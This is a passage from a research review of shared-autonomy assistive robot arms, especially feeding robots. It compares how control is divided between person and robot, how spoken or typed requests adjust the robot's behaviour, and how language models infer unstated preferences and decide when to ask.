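*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model reach and carry, and the person grasp and release. The person starts the arm with a spoken instruction. A small network checks images from a wrist camera for signs of an approaching grasp or release. If it finds them and the model is also about to move the gripper, the system hands control to the person and alerts them with a message on the screen and a vibration or similar signal through the joystick. The person can also step in at any time by moving the joystick. While they steer, the software treats their command as an imprecise measurement of what they intend and guides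 the model towards actions that fit it.

Seventeen able-bodied novices used the system to rearrange objects on a table to match a picture:

| Method | Work completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model alone | 13.7% | Ran out of time (7 minutes) |
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 306 seconds |
| *Assistron* | 91.3% | 325 seconds |

People using *Assistron* steered or spoke for 56.5 per cent of the time, or about 183 seconds. That is around two-fifths less than if they had steered throughout with the joystick alone. They rated *Assistron* as less mentally and physically demanding than the joystick and were more willing to use it again, but they gave it lower scores for trust and for doing what they wanted.

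The system gives the person the phases that its model handles poorly. These include grasping, which demands the finest control from a person. Someone with very limited hand movement might want the robot to grasp while they choose the route, but the system doesn't offer this. Song and colleagues plan to work with people who have motor impairments but have not yet done so.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, also combine a joystick with a vision-language-action model, but they blend the two commands after the model has produced its own. The robot acts alone whenever the joystick is idle. When the person moves it, one of three rules sets α:

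- Takeover sets α to 0, so the person has full control.
- Equal blending sets α to 0.5.
- Cosine blending sets α to 1 / (1 + exp(−6 × cos(angle))), where the angle is between the person's command and the model's.

Under the cosine rule, α is almost 1 if the person's and the robot's commands agree, 0.5 if they are at right angles and almost 0 if they are opposed. A person who wants to steer but whose commands happen to agree with the robot's therefore gets almost no control. Blending can also go wrong when both commands are sensible. If the model's command would pass an obstacle on the left and the person's would pass it on the right, their average may hit it.

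Fourteen able-bodied people used the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. On the real arm, the model alone succeeded in 8.3 per cent of attempts and the joystick alone in 34.5 per cent. Cosine blending succeeded in 67.2 per cent, equal blending in 64.3 and takeover in 77.4, with people steering less than half the time. Six of the 13 ranked takeover first, and none ranked the joystick alone first. Takeover doesn't mix the model's commands with the person's, so these people seem to have wanted the robot to act on its own only when they let go of the joystick.

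One man with quadriplegia, who was very experienced with robot arms, disagreed and ranked the plain joystick first. He also rated its workload lowest, at 27.5 out of 100 against 36.7 to 44.2 for the others. Yet on the real arm, he succeeded as often with the new methods as with the joystick and finished 15.5 per cent faster. He had no training with the new methods and didn't know which one was running, so practice might have changed his mind.

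Fu and colleagues also tested this system, and 8 of their 12 participants ranked it last. Some complained that it resisted their inputs. The two studies used different tasks, and a team may not tune a rival's system as well as its own. The difficulty of manual control may also matter, since people have more reason to put up with an assertive robot if they can't easily do the task without it. Fu and colleagues' participants sat beside the table and did well with a plain joystick, but Zhou and colleagues' participants struggled with one while watching through a webcam.

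Neither system lets a person choose in advance which aspects to automate. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a person can take over any movement by steering. They can also open or close the gripper and keep the model from reversing this for a few seconds. But they have to intervene each time, and if they let go of the joystick to rest, the robot starts moving by itself.

### Showing the guess through motion

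Steering is better evidence of a person's goal if they know which goal the robot has inferred. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, convey the robot's inference through its movement. If a cup and a box of tissues stand close together, the shortest paths to them look the same at first. Their robot swings a little to one side early on so that the person can see which object it is heading for. The software scores each possible movement by adding its progress towards the goal to a measure of clarity, which is how much better the movement fits that goal than the most similar alternative. A weight sets how much clarity counts.

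Twenty people tried this in a simple simulation with two neighbouring targets. Halfway through each attempt, the researchers asked whether the robot had understood them. With ordinary help, people thought it had in 38 per cent of attempts, and they correctly identified which target the robot had guessed in only 54 per cent, little better than chance. With a medium weight on clarity, both figures were 96 per cent. A higher weight raised them to 99 per cent, but some people found the motion too assertive.

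With a real arm and two boxes 8 centimetres apart, 15 people used 27 per cent less joystick input and found the robot much more intuitive, but took 12 per cent longer. The robot's share of the motion ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on its confidence and its distance from the target, and it took over completely if the person let go. Users couldn't change how control was divided. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they warn that a clear, strong movement towards the wrong object could be harder to ignore.

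Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, displayed the robot's probability for each goal on a screen. In an online study with 25 people and a laboratory study with 10, people steered less when they could see these probabilities. They tended to let go when the robot's guess was right and to step in when it was wrong.

The inference also has to change, because someone who wants the fork and can see that the robot already favours it has little reason to push the joystick. Hoegerman and colleagues changed the steering model to penalise effort more under a goal the robot already considers likely, which makes a push stronger evidence for some other goal. They also let the robot's share of control grow while the joystick was idle. In a third study, 12 people did kitchen tasks with fewer inputs than with the same display and the old inference.

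### From goals to aspects of a task

These systems all adjust their help to the person's input, but designers or the robot's own performance determine which parts of the task the help covers. The same is true of a prosthetic arm that *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. Its designers chose to assist with only one aspect, turning the wrist. The arm does this using a camera while the wearer reaches for an object, and the wearer decides when to change phase and completes the grasp.

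A robot could estimate which aspects of a task a person wants help with in much the same way as it estimates their goals. In a hypothetical example, a feeding robot chooses how to pick up each piece of food, and the person can override its choice with a joystick. The person does so in three of four meals.

The robot wants to know the chance that this person would rather choose. Before the first meal, it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). After some meals, the estimate is

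(meals with an override + 1) / (meals + 2)

Three overrides in four meals give an estimated probability of 4/6, or 0.67, that the person wants to make the choice. Suppose the penalty is 3 for automating the choice when the person wanted to make it, and 1 for asking when they didn't want to be asked. The expected penalty is 3 × 0.67 = 2.0 for automating and 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 for asking, so the robot should ask.

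| Meals with an override, out of 4 | Chance the person wants to choose | Expected cost of automating | Expected cost of asking | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.33 | Ask |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.67 | Ask |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.83 | Automate |

With these penalties for the two mistakes, the robot should automate only if the chance is below 0.25. That would take three meals without an override, or seven meals with one override. The penalties are guesses, and they strongly affect the robot's decision. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5, and one override in four meals would no longer make the robot ask.

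The robot would keep separate counts for the timing of the bite and for the transfer to the mouth. For one person, it could then ask how to pick up the food but handle the transfer by itself. Goal inference would still identify the piece of food, and the counts would determine which steps the robot performs.

### Why an override is ambiguous

Using the count means assuming that people override the robot because they want to choose, but they may also override it because it made a mistake. In Fu and colleagues' study, people had to override one of the comparison systems repeatedly because it kept guessing the wrong task. Those overrides are weak evidence about whether people would have wanted help with the right task.

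An override is stronger evidence that a person wants to choose for themselves when the robot rarely fails. Suppose one person wants to choose and overrides the robot in three-quarters of meals, while another is happy with automation and overrides it only when it fails. If the robot fails in half of meals, the first person has a 42 per cent chance of overriding it in exactly three meals out of four, and the second has a 25 per cent chance. If the user was equally likely to be either person beforehand, three overrides in four meals make it only 63 per cent likely that the user is the first. If the robot fails in one meal in ten, the same three overrides make it 99 per cent likely.

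It would help to record what the robot was about to do and whether it would probably have worked, because overriding a good plan is much better evidence that a person wants control than overriding a bad one. Even when the plan was good, the person may have wanted a different piece of fruit (a goal) or a gentler angle (a preference about the result). Comparing the person's choice with the robot's might separate some of these cases. If the person takes over and then does exactly what the robot had planned, they probably wanted to do it themselves.

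People also adapt to the assistance. Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that they don't, but one of their participants let the robot do most of the task and only nudged it towards the right object. This person never steered along one axis because the robot always handled it. A learning system would be wrong to treat those inputs as the person's natural way of steering. The same problem affects any robot that retrains on commands people gave while it was helping them.

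A lack of overrides is also ambiguous. The person may be content, find the joystick tiring, or have learned that overriding the arm isn't worth the effort. Once the robot starts asking, it no longer gets overrides and has to learn from the answers. If the person keeps replying that the robot should decide, the robot should count those replies as evidence that the person wants automation.

One partial remedy is for the robot to occasionally hand over a phase without being asked and see whether the person takes control or hands it straight back. This would take a little time and interrupt some meals, but it would show what people do when they don't have to fight the arm for control, which overrides can't show. The person could settle many of these cases sooner by stating their preference directly.

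## Let the person say which help is wanted

A person can say "I'll tell you when I'm ready" in a couple of seconds, whereas a robot that counts overrides may take several meals to learn the same thing. The effect of saying it depends on the robot's software. In some systems, words only change how the joystick moves the arm, while in others a request can change the robot's plan for a whole meal, including who does what.

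### Words that change what the joystick does

In *LILA*, Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) used words to help people control a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. They recorded the arm's movements while guiding it by hand through a few tasks, then trained a neural network to compress each movement into two numbers and rebuild it from those numbers and the arm's position. To control the arm, the user supplies the two numbers with the joystick, and the network turns them into movement.

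The arm's position often isn't enough to tell what the person wants to do. When the robot's hand is next to a jug of milk, the person might want to lift the jug, pour from it or slide it aside, and two axes can't control all of these motions. So the network also takes an instruction. With "Place the cereal bowl on the tray", one axis might control the hand's distance from the bowl and the other its angle to the bowl. With an instruction to pour the milk, one axis might tilt the jug and the other raise it.

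One participant gave the instruction "yellow in purple". The software searched the instructions that online workers had written for the training tasks and found the closest in meaning, which was to put the yellow banana in the purple basket. It then used that sentence in place of the participant's, so the joystick moved the hand much as it had moved in the banana demonstrations. The software matched every instruction to the right task for four of the five tasks. For the fifth it matched 67 per cent, though that figure rests on only a few instructions. However, it also matches a request for an unfamiliar task to the nearest familiar one, so the person has to notice the mistake and let go of the joystick.

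Ten university students each tried two of the five tasks with this system, with an ordinary joystick that needed mode switching, and with a robot that acted alone on their instruction. They got significantly further with this system than with the other two, and moved the arm more smoothly. They often failed at the last step, which could require fine control, as in pouring. The autonomous robot was at a disadvantage because it had 30 demonstrations per task, and Karamcheti and colleagues estimated that it needed 50 to 100.

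In this system, the person can use words to select the task but not to change how the work is divided. The person always controls the pace while the network coordinates the joints, so they can't tell the network to do the grasp by itself.

### Corrections during the motion

Many of those students called out corrections when the arm strayed, such as "a little to the right", which the system had no way to use. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, built a version that could. At each moment it calculates

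hand movement = B × joystick position

where B is a grid of numbers with six rows, for three directions and three rotations, and two columns, one for each joystick axis. The network works out B from the most recent thing the person said.

Suppose someone wants to slide a book into a shelf with a few millimetres to spare on either side. After the first instruction, the column for one axis might hold 0.8 for forwards and 0.6 for upwards (these numbers are invented), so a push along that axis carries the book towards the shelf. The book arrives at a slant and won't go in. The person says "tilt down a little bit", and the column changes to 1 for tilt and 0 for everything else. The same push now only turns the hand, so the person can level the book. They then press a button to cancel the correction and carry on.

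A language model, GPT-3, first sorts each sentence by whether its meaning depends on the objects in the scene, as "towards the blue marker" does. "Tilt down" means the same thing everywhere, so the software ignores the objects, and one recorded example is enough to use that correction in any task. The researchers needed only 50 demonstrations of whole tasks, and they recorded the corrections in less than two hours with the robot.

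In a study with 12 university students, people using the corrections were significantly more likely to grasp the object, carry it to its target and finish the task than people using the version without corrections or an autonomous robot. They also rated the system significantly better on six of seven questions.

Some participants soon stopped using the original instruction and did most of the task through corrections, moving one axis at a time. Cui and colleagues regard this as overuse and a sign that the basic controls need to feel more natural, but these people may also have wanted direct control. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, for the same reason that a joystick override is hard to interpret.

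"Rotate" and "tilt" were ambiguous because some people meant them from their own point of view and others from the robot's. The software also interprets each sentence on its own, so "undo that" and "no, the other way" don't work.

### Requests that rewrite the robot's plan

A request can change who does what only if it changes the robot's plan. Many robots store their plan as a behaviour tree, a branching structure that the software runs through from the root. The branches determine which step comes next, and the ends of the branches carry out actions or check conditions. Each step returns a status of succeeded, failed or still running. A language model can edit the tree because its parts are named.

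*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes software that builds a tree-structured plan from one video of a person doing a task and displays the plan in words. The person can then ask for changes through a microphone. If they mention that a cup is full, for example, the language model may make the robot carry it more slowly. They can also restore the previous version, and the robot moves only once they send the plan.

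Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, applied this idea to an arm that feeds people, gives them drinks and holds a cloth for wiping their mouths. They first interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and found 46 types of request. Some interviewees wanted opposite things. One thought it would be useful for the robot to choose the next bite when eating with others. Another said that hitting a switch and waiting for something to happen would make them feel no longer in control. By Jenamani and colleagues' own count, their arm can meet 36 of the 46 types, compared with 17 for the arm that Nanavati and colleagues tested outside the laboratory.

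By default, the robot chooses the next bite and picks it up after 10 seconds unless the person changes the choice. It then asks the person to confirm they are ready, waits for them to open their mouth, and brings the fork. This roughly leaves picking up the food to the robot and the timing to the person. The tree has settings for each of these steps, such as speed (low, medium or high), the wait before the robot continues by itself (5 to 100 seconds), and whether to ask for confirmation.

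A person speaks or types a request, and a language model, GPT-4o, converts it into changes to these settings. It can also add a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat to a resting position. The software checks that the changes have the right form and name real settings, and if they don't, it prompts the language model again, up to three times. A separate safety check then rejects any value outside the allowed range, with no second attempt. In one test, it rejected a request to hold the mouth wipe 3 centimetres from the face. Finally, the language model writes a short summary of what changed and what failed.

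People can also invent gestures. They name and describe the gesture, then record a few examples of making it and a few of not making it. The language model then writes a small program to detect it. The researchers tested eight gestures with three people without disabilities, whose movements they restricted with straps. Programs tuned to each person scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while untuned programs scored 0.63.

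### Six meals at home

Two of the paper's co-authors, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, each ate three meals with the robot at home: one alone, one in front of the television and one in company. The robot treated a nod as the end of a sip, but the person with multiple sclerosis dipped their head when leaning forward to the straw, so the robot moved the cup away too soon. They asked to end sips with a button instead. The language model made the change but also applied it to the fork and the mouth wipe.

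The person asked what the default and the other options were, then tried three more wordings, none of which worked. Their fifth request named all three tools, with sensors to end a bite and the button to end a sip or a wipe, and the robot then did what they wanted. The summaries helped because the person could see each time that the change was wrong.

The paper's log lists 29 requests for changes over the six meals. Of these, 17 concerned who does what or who decides when, and the rest were about matters such as speed, sauce and keeping the robot quiet. Going by the system's replies, the 17 turned out as follows:

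| What the request concerned | Requests | Done as asked | Partly done | Rejected | Wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal that starts or ends a bite, sip or wipe | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Confirmation screens | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The wait before the robot continues by itself | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The table makes the system look somewhat worse than it was, because the four wrong changes in the first row were all attempts at the button for sips. Most of the partial results came from requests that worked for one tool but failed for another. For example, the robot stopped asking for confirmation before picking up a bite but still asked before bringing the fork. In the worst case, a request to stop showing confirmation screens reached the system as "top show", probably because of a speech recognition error. The system set the robot to ask for confirmation,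 and the person had to repeat the request.

The requests changed with the setting. The person with the spinal cord injury removed the confirmation screens when eating alone, then asked for them back in company and again in front of the television. In company, he also changed the signal from opening his mouth to holding it open for five seconds, because talking could set off the original. The other person set the robot to continue after 5 seconds while watching television and after 100 seconds in company. Even 100 seconds was too short, and they spent the meal watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. They planned to set a much longer wait next time, but the software allows at most 100 seconds.

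Both wanted more control over timing when they were with other people, while the interviewee who would have the robot choose the bite wanted less to do. Nobody could have predicted these choices from the setting alone, which is a good reason to let people state them.

On average across the meals, the robot picked up food successfully 89 per cent of the time and delivered it 93 per cent of the time. The researchers had to step in 18 times, mainly for equipment and web page faults, and answered 20 questions. Both participants rated their control and independence higher with the robot than with their human caregivers, and one found it easier to explain his preferences to the robot. But they had helped to design the system since 2022, so they knew what to ask for much better than a new user would.

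An occupational therapist who had not worked on the system then made up ten situations and adjusted the robot for each. The therapist gave full marks for success and 4.6 out of 5 for ease, but one error was more worrying. When the therapist asked the robot to bring each bite without waiting for a signal, the system reported success even though it had confused the open-mouth signal with the confirmation screen. A second wording had the same result. The therapist found the mistake by asking whether an open mouth was still necessary, and the third wording worked. A person who trusted the first reply would have been left waiting for the fork. It would be safer to generate the summary directly from the settings, without a language model, and the person could check it with an empty fork.

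### Explicit instructions take effort

A precise request gets better results, but the person has to work out what to say. Scalise, Bisk and colleagues (2018) studied this trade-off in *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication*. They showed online participants pictures of cups and bottles on a table and asked them to write instructions for a robot that had to move everything onto a tray with one arm. Some objects block others, so the robot's planning software can spend a long time searching for an order that works.

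The first experiment had 50 participants and scenes with three to seven objects. At first, people used a range of approaches, and many stated only the goal. After Scalise and colleagues explained how the robot plans, almost everyone switched to listing the objects one by one. After learning that the robot also accepted partial orders, in which one group of objects goes before another, many switched to those. Stating the goal did not help the planning software. Both kinds of ordering made it much faster, but full lists became tiring as the number of objects grew. Partial orders took less effort and kept much of the speedup.

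In the second experiment, 50 other people saw scenes with 24 objects. Most stated goals or general strategies, and they resisted giving a full list even after the explanation. Their ratings of mental effort rose once the training began and stayed higher, while their satisfaction with their own instructions fell. The explanations always came in the same order, so tiredness may account for some of the rise in effort. Participants also never saw a robot move, so they could not find out whether a vague instruction would have been good enough.

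Giving a robot instructions takes work, and people who spell out every step are doing the planning themselves. That may suit someone who wants to choose the order of a meal, but a robot that needs exact wording doesn't help someone who wants less to do. In an earlier trial with nine people, one began with careful step-by-step instructions, got bored and ended up giving vague ones. Engineers should probably expect the same at the dinner table, and design for requests like "you do the drinks" without requiring a list of settings.

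### What words do better than steering

The main advantage of words is that people can directly name the aspect of the help they care about. After an override, the software has to infer what the person objected to, while a sentence about who chooses leaves much less to infer. People can also say what they want before the first meal, when there are no overrides to count.

Corrections given in words can also carry over to new tasks. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the robot's program, and when the robot fails, a person corrects it, for example by saying that it should grasp the cup from the top. The software saves the lesson as a written rule and uses it whenever it writes another program. Six people taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then to stand a box upright on a shelf. The second task took an average of 4.67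 corrections per trial without saved rules and 0.83 with the rules each person had built up on the first task. With those rules, three of the six people made no corrections on the second task.

The two tasks were similar, so this is evidence only that rules carry over between similar tasks. The rules also concerned how to do the task, and the study didn't test whether preferences about help carry over in the same way. There is no obvious reason why they couldn't, since "let me do the grasping" makes sense for a box as well as a cup. But someone who likes to grasp cups may not want to grasp hot pans, so the robot should check before it applies the rule to a riskier task.

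Chen and colleagues also found that, over eight tasks, their robot succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts after corrections from a human expert and in 30 of 80 after corrections generated by a vision-language model. The expert evidently noticed things the model missed, though a beginner's comments are likely to be less useful than an expert's.

However, a request can only change what the designers have made adjustable. The person with multiple sclerosis wanted more sauce on the potato wedges and less on the chicken, but Jenamani and colleagues' software had a single setting for dipping, so the person had to change it between bites. The person also thought making a full set of requests for every new situation would be tiring. They suggested that people describe where and with whom they are eating, and that the software then propose choices for them to adjust.

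### When speech is a poor fit

Speech can be awkward at a shared meal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants preferred a web page to voice commands when they were in company, and Jenamani and colleagues' participants told the robot to be quiet at all four meals they ate in company or in front of the television. Other signals can be awkward too. In *WAFFLE*, where the signals included opening the mouth, one participant complained that having to signal for food, or to stop it coming, got in the way of conversation.

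Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, asked six people with disabilities to imagine eating out with a robot's help. One wanted voice recognition that could ignore other people's voices and restaurant noise. Another would press buttons on a good day but might need more help choosing when tired or sore. As a group, they wanted several ways to give commands and a robot that replied with little more than a beep or a light. People may revise these opinions once they have used such a robot, but the wish for alternatives fits the six real meals, where people mostly used typed or spoken requests to set up buttons, gestures and timers.

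Delay is another problem. Kashyap and colleagues' review describes VoicePilot, which 11 older adults used to control a feeding robot by talking to it through a language model. It was slow to respond, and ambiguous commands led to movements that people had not intended. The delay matters far more when someone wants the fork to stop than when they are changing a setting before dinner.

Words are therefore better for dividing the work than for directing each step. Before a meal, someone could tell the robot to pick up the food and wait for a button press. They could then eat without talking to it unless something changed. A stop button should never depend on speech recognition or a language model.

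This arrangement also helps people whose speech is hard for software to recognise, since they only occasionally need it to understand a request. Typing is an alternative but may be slow. The man with the spinal cord injury controlled his tablet with a tracker that followed a reflective dot on his nose. The studies offer little evidence on how well language-based control works for people with unclear speech, and the tests of *LILA* and of spoken-style corrections used university students.

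One of Kashyap and colleagues' participants suggested that an aide could correct the robot when it misunderstood, because an aide knows the person's history and can better interpret what they meant. That would probably reduce errors, but it would also give the aide influence over settings meant to record what the person eating wants. The software could show that person any change an aide makes and let them undo it with a button or gesture they already use.

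## Infer what an instruction left out, and ask when unsure

People can state only the preferences they think of. Someone who tells a robot to throw away a can probably won't add that it should avoid the drill on the floor, because a human helper wouldn't need to be told. Andi Peng of MIT led three papers in 2024 that use a language model's general knowledge to fill such gaps. In one, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, the model infers the missing preference from a change in the person's behaviour, and the robot asks the person when the model's guesses are too uncertain. This method builds on a simpler one that uses only the instruction.

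### Keeping only what the instruction needs

A state abstraction is a simplified picture of a scene that keeps only what matters for the task. It helps a robot learn from few demonstrations, because the robot can't mistake an irrelevant detail, such as a brush lying on the table, for the reason behind a movement. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, build one from the instruction in three steps:

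1. Software finds the objects in a camera image and lists their names and colours as text.
2. The language model GPT-4 answers yes or no, for each possible object type and colour, to whether it could matter for the instruction.
3. Software turns the image into a mask, with ones where the relevant objects are and zeros everywhere else.

The robot then learns a policy, here a neural network that takes the mask and outputs an action. Training minimizes the squared difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's. The policy never receives the instruction, since the mask already reflects it.

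Across 13 simulated tasks, policies trained on masks did better than policies trained on whole images at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50. In a study, 18 people took significantly longer to choose the relevant features by hand than to correct a list GPT-4 had filled in, and the resulting policies performed about equally well. The masks also helped with some loose instructions. After demonstrations of "Bring me a tomato" and "Bring me an apple", the robot did better on "Bring me a fruit" than a standard imitation learner.

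The method fails when the instruction omits something that affects the person's behaviour. Given "throw away the can", GPT-4 would keep the can and the bin and drop everything else. Suppose a person walks straight to the bin when a shirt lies on the floor, but steps a metre to the left when a drill lies there. The mask removes both the shirt and the drill, so the policy gets the same input in both scenes. If the demonstrations are split evenly between the two, the policy minimises squared error by going half a metre left every time. The robot would make a pointless detour round the shirt and might still hit the drill.

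### Treating a change in behaviour as a clue

The conflict between those two demonstrations is also evidence that the person cares about something they didn't mention. Peng and colleagues turn it into a procedure:

1. Software compares pairs of demonstrations. It picks out a pair if the paths are more than 0.2 apart, a threshold the researchers chose from their experiments, and the instruction gives both scenes the same abstraction.
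2. GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes share, a list of what appears in only one of them, and a statement that the person took a different path. It returns a few preferences that could explain the change, with probabilities that add up to 1.
3. If the guesses are concentrated enough, the software takes the likeliest. Otherwise the robot asks the person to describe their preference.
4. Software adds the preference to the yes-or-no questions about objects and colours, builds new masks and trains the policy on them.

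For the shirt and the drill, GPT-4 might give "avoid electronics" a probability of 0.8. If the questions included that preference, GPT-4 would keep the drill in the mask and remove the shirt, so the policy could learn when to step aside. It would also keep a laptop in the mask, even if no demonstration had included one.

Peng and colleagues tell GPT-4 only that the paths differ, without giving it the paths themselves, because movement is hard for software to describe in words. The procedure produces a single preference, so it has no obvious way to represent someone who both avoids electronics and likes cans to go in the recycling.

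### Deciding when to ask

The robot decides whether to ask by calculating entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the guesses:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when one guess has all the probability. With base-2 logarithms, three guesses with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.92. The robot acts if the entropy is below 1.0 and asks otherwise, so here it acts.

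Peng and colleagues don't state which logarithm they used. Base 2 gives entropy in bits, while the natural logarithm gives it in nats, which are larger units (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). The choice makes no difference in clear cases but does in those between:

| Probabilities of the guesses | Bits | Nats | Rule in bits | Rule in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.64 | Act | Act |
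| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Ask | Act |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | Ask | Act |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.39 | Ask | Ask |

If the 1.0 threshold is in nats, a robot with two equally likely guesses would pick one at random without asking, so anyone who reuses the threshold should settle the units first.

When the number of guesses varies, a fixed entropy threshold can also make the robot act on a less likely guess and ask about a more likely one. Two guesses with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.99 bits, so the robot acts with a 45 per cent chance of being wrong. One guess of 0.7 and six of 0.05 give 1.66 bits, so it asks, although its best guess has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

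Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a rule that avoids this problem. Their robot helps a person cook and has to work out which dish they are making. With n plausible dishes, it asks if

H > C × log n

where C is the current cost of interrupting. Dividing both sides by log n gives a number between 0 and 1 that is the same in bits and nats. It is 0.99 for the pair of guesses and 0.59 for the set of seven, so with C at 0.75 the robot would ask about the pair and act on the seven. C is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from asking several questions in a row.

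In 967 simulated cooking sessions, this robot asked an average of 1.94 questions. Asking questions raised the share of steps at which it identified the right dish from 57.5 per cent to 75.2 per cent with a small language model and 78.9 per cent with a larger one. The simulated cooks never made mistakes, and the only real trials were three demonstrations with members of the research group. The robot was also inferring a goal, which later actions tend to reveal, whereas a hidden preference may not show up until the robot has done something unwelcome.

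The choice of question matters too. Peng and colleagues ask the person to describe their preference, whereas Ghose and colleagues choose the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) also considers how easy a question is to answer, because an unsure or mistaken answer leads to more questions. The robot in that paper has to find one of several similar objects and asks about a visible feature such as colour or shape.

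None of these rules accounts for how much harm a wrong guess would do. A 20 per cent chance of error is tolerable when the robot is choosing a bin but not when it is carrying something past a hot stove. It would make sense to compare the expected harm of a mistake with the burden of asking the user, as with the feeding robot that weighed asking against automating.

### What the experiments found

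Peng and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm, without having it ask questions. They used three tasks (picking up, putting down and sweeping) with three hidden preferences each, which made nine scenarios. In one, the instruction was to sweep food into the sink, and the demonstrator went around the stove when it was hot and across it when it wasn't. Each scenario had 20 demonstrations, ten with the feature that mattered and ten without. The demonstrations covered only part of each preference, while the test scenes covered all of it.

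The preference method tended to beat both the instruction-only method and ordinary imitation from whole images, but the gain was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. Each policy was tested on five scenes, so one scene changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Peng and colleagues call the support for their hypothesis soft and say more trials may be needed.

Even this result came under favourable conditions. The simulator supplied correct labels for every object, and the researchers built the demonstrations so that the hidden preference caused the change in behaviour. They also decided what a typical person would want and counted objects as hot if they were red or dark red.

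Peng and colleagues tested the questions on preferences that general knowledge can't settle: a favourite food, a preferred dish for serving it and a type of object to avoid. GPT-4's guesses had significantly higher entropy in these three scenarios than in the original nine. The researchers chose the threshold of 1.0 after seeing these results, so the results don't show how well it would work in other scenarios.

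Twelve people aged 18 to 29 then read short background stories, such as having guests over for dinner, and told the system what they wanted in two ways, by writing down their preference and by editing GPT-4's list of relevant objects and colours. They found writing the preference significantly less demanding, both mentally and physically, and felt less rushed and less frustrated. Peng and colleagues say they expected this, because writing a sentence is easier than correcting a list. Participants rated the two methods' performance about equally (p = 0.14). But the study asked everyone for a preference every time, so it doesn't show whether the entropy rule picks good moments to ask.

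Policies that used the stated preferences did significantly better than the instruction-only method, the strongest rival. They also did better than the version of the preference method that relied on GPT-4's best guess. Peng and colleagues measured success against lists that the same people had edited by hand. This was reasonable, but people found the editing frustrating, so the lists may contain mistakes.

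Finally, the researchers taught the method to Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In the demonstrations, the operator steered it straight to the bin when a shirt lay on the floor, but round a drill. In new scenes, the robot walked round a laptop and across a pair of trousers. In a second task, it learned to put drinks in the recycling bin if there was one and in the rubbish otherwise. Peng and colleagues report consistent success but give no counts.

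The laptop result is the most striking in the paper, because the robot had never seen anyone avoid a laptop. But it doesn't show that the robot had learned to avoid electronics, since drills and laptops, unlike shirts and trousers, are also hard, expensive and easy to trip over. A hammer would be a better test, because someone who avoids electronics might step over it, but someone worried about tripping would not.

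### Showing the model what the person did

GPT-4 is given the fact that the person took different paths, but not which one was the detour. Someone who walks straight past shirts but around drills therefore produces the same prompt as someone who walks around shirts but over drills. If GPT-4 wrongly guessed that the first person avoids stepping on clothes, the new mask would keep the shirt and remove the drill. The policy would then learn to go straight when a shirt is visible and to step aside when neither object is visible.

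Much stronger language models have replaced GPT-4 since 2023, and they would probably guess better. But no model can recover a direction the prompt leaves out. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using the person's movements.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li et al., 2024) does this and also checks whether the guess explains the behaviour. The robot learns a reward function instead of a policy, starting from an incomplete set of features. It plans the best path under its current reward, and the language model GPT-4o compares that path with the person's demonstration. GPT-4o then names one feature that could explain the difference, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to measure it. The software adds the feature, learns new weights and plans again until the planned path is close enough to the demonstration. Because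 each round adds a feature, it can find several missing ones.

They tested this with a simulated arm carrying a mug of coffee to places that were not in the demonstrations. The scores below run from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best:

| What the person cares about | Features added one at a time | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
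| Keeping away from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Keeping the mug low over the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Keeping the mug upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Keeping away from the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Adding features one at a time helped most with the laptop and made no real difference with the person. The researchers attributed the weaker results of the other two methods to irrelevant features. The gap widened in a later test on Spot because the room was cluttered and a model that wrote the whole reward by itself included the robot's position relative to every object.

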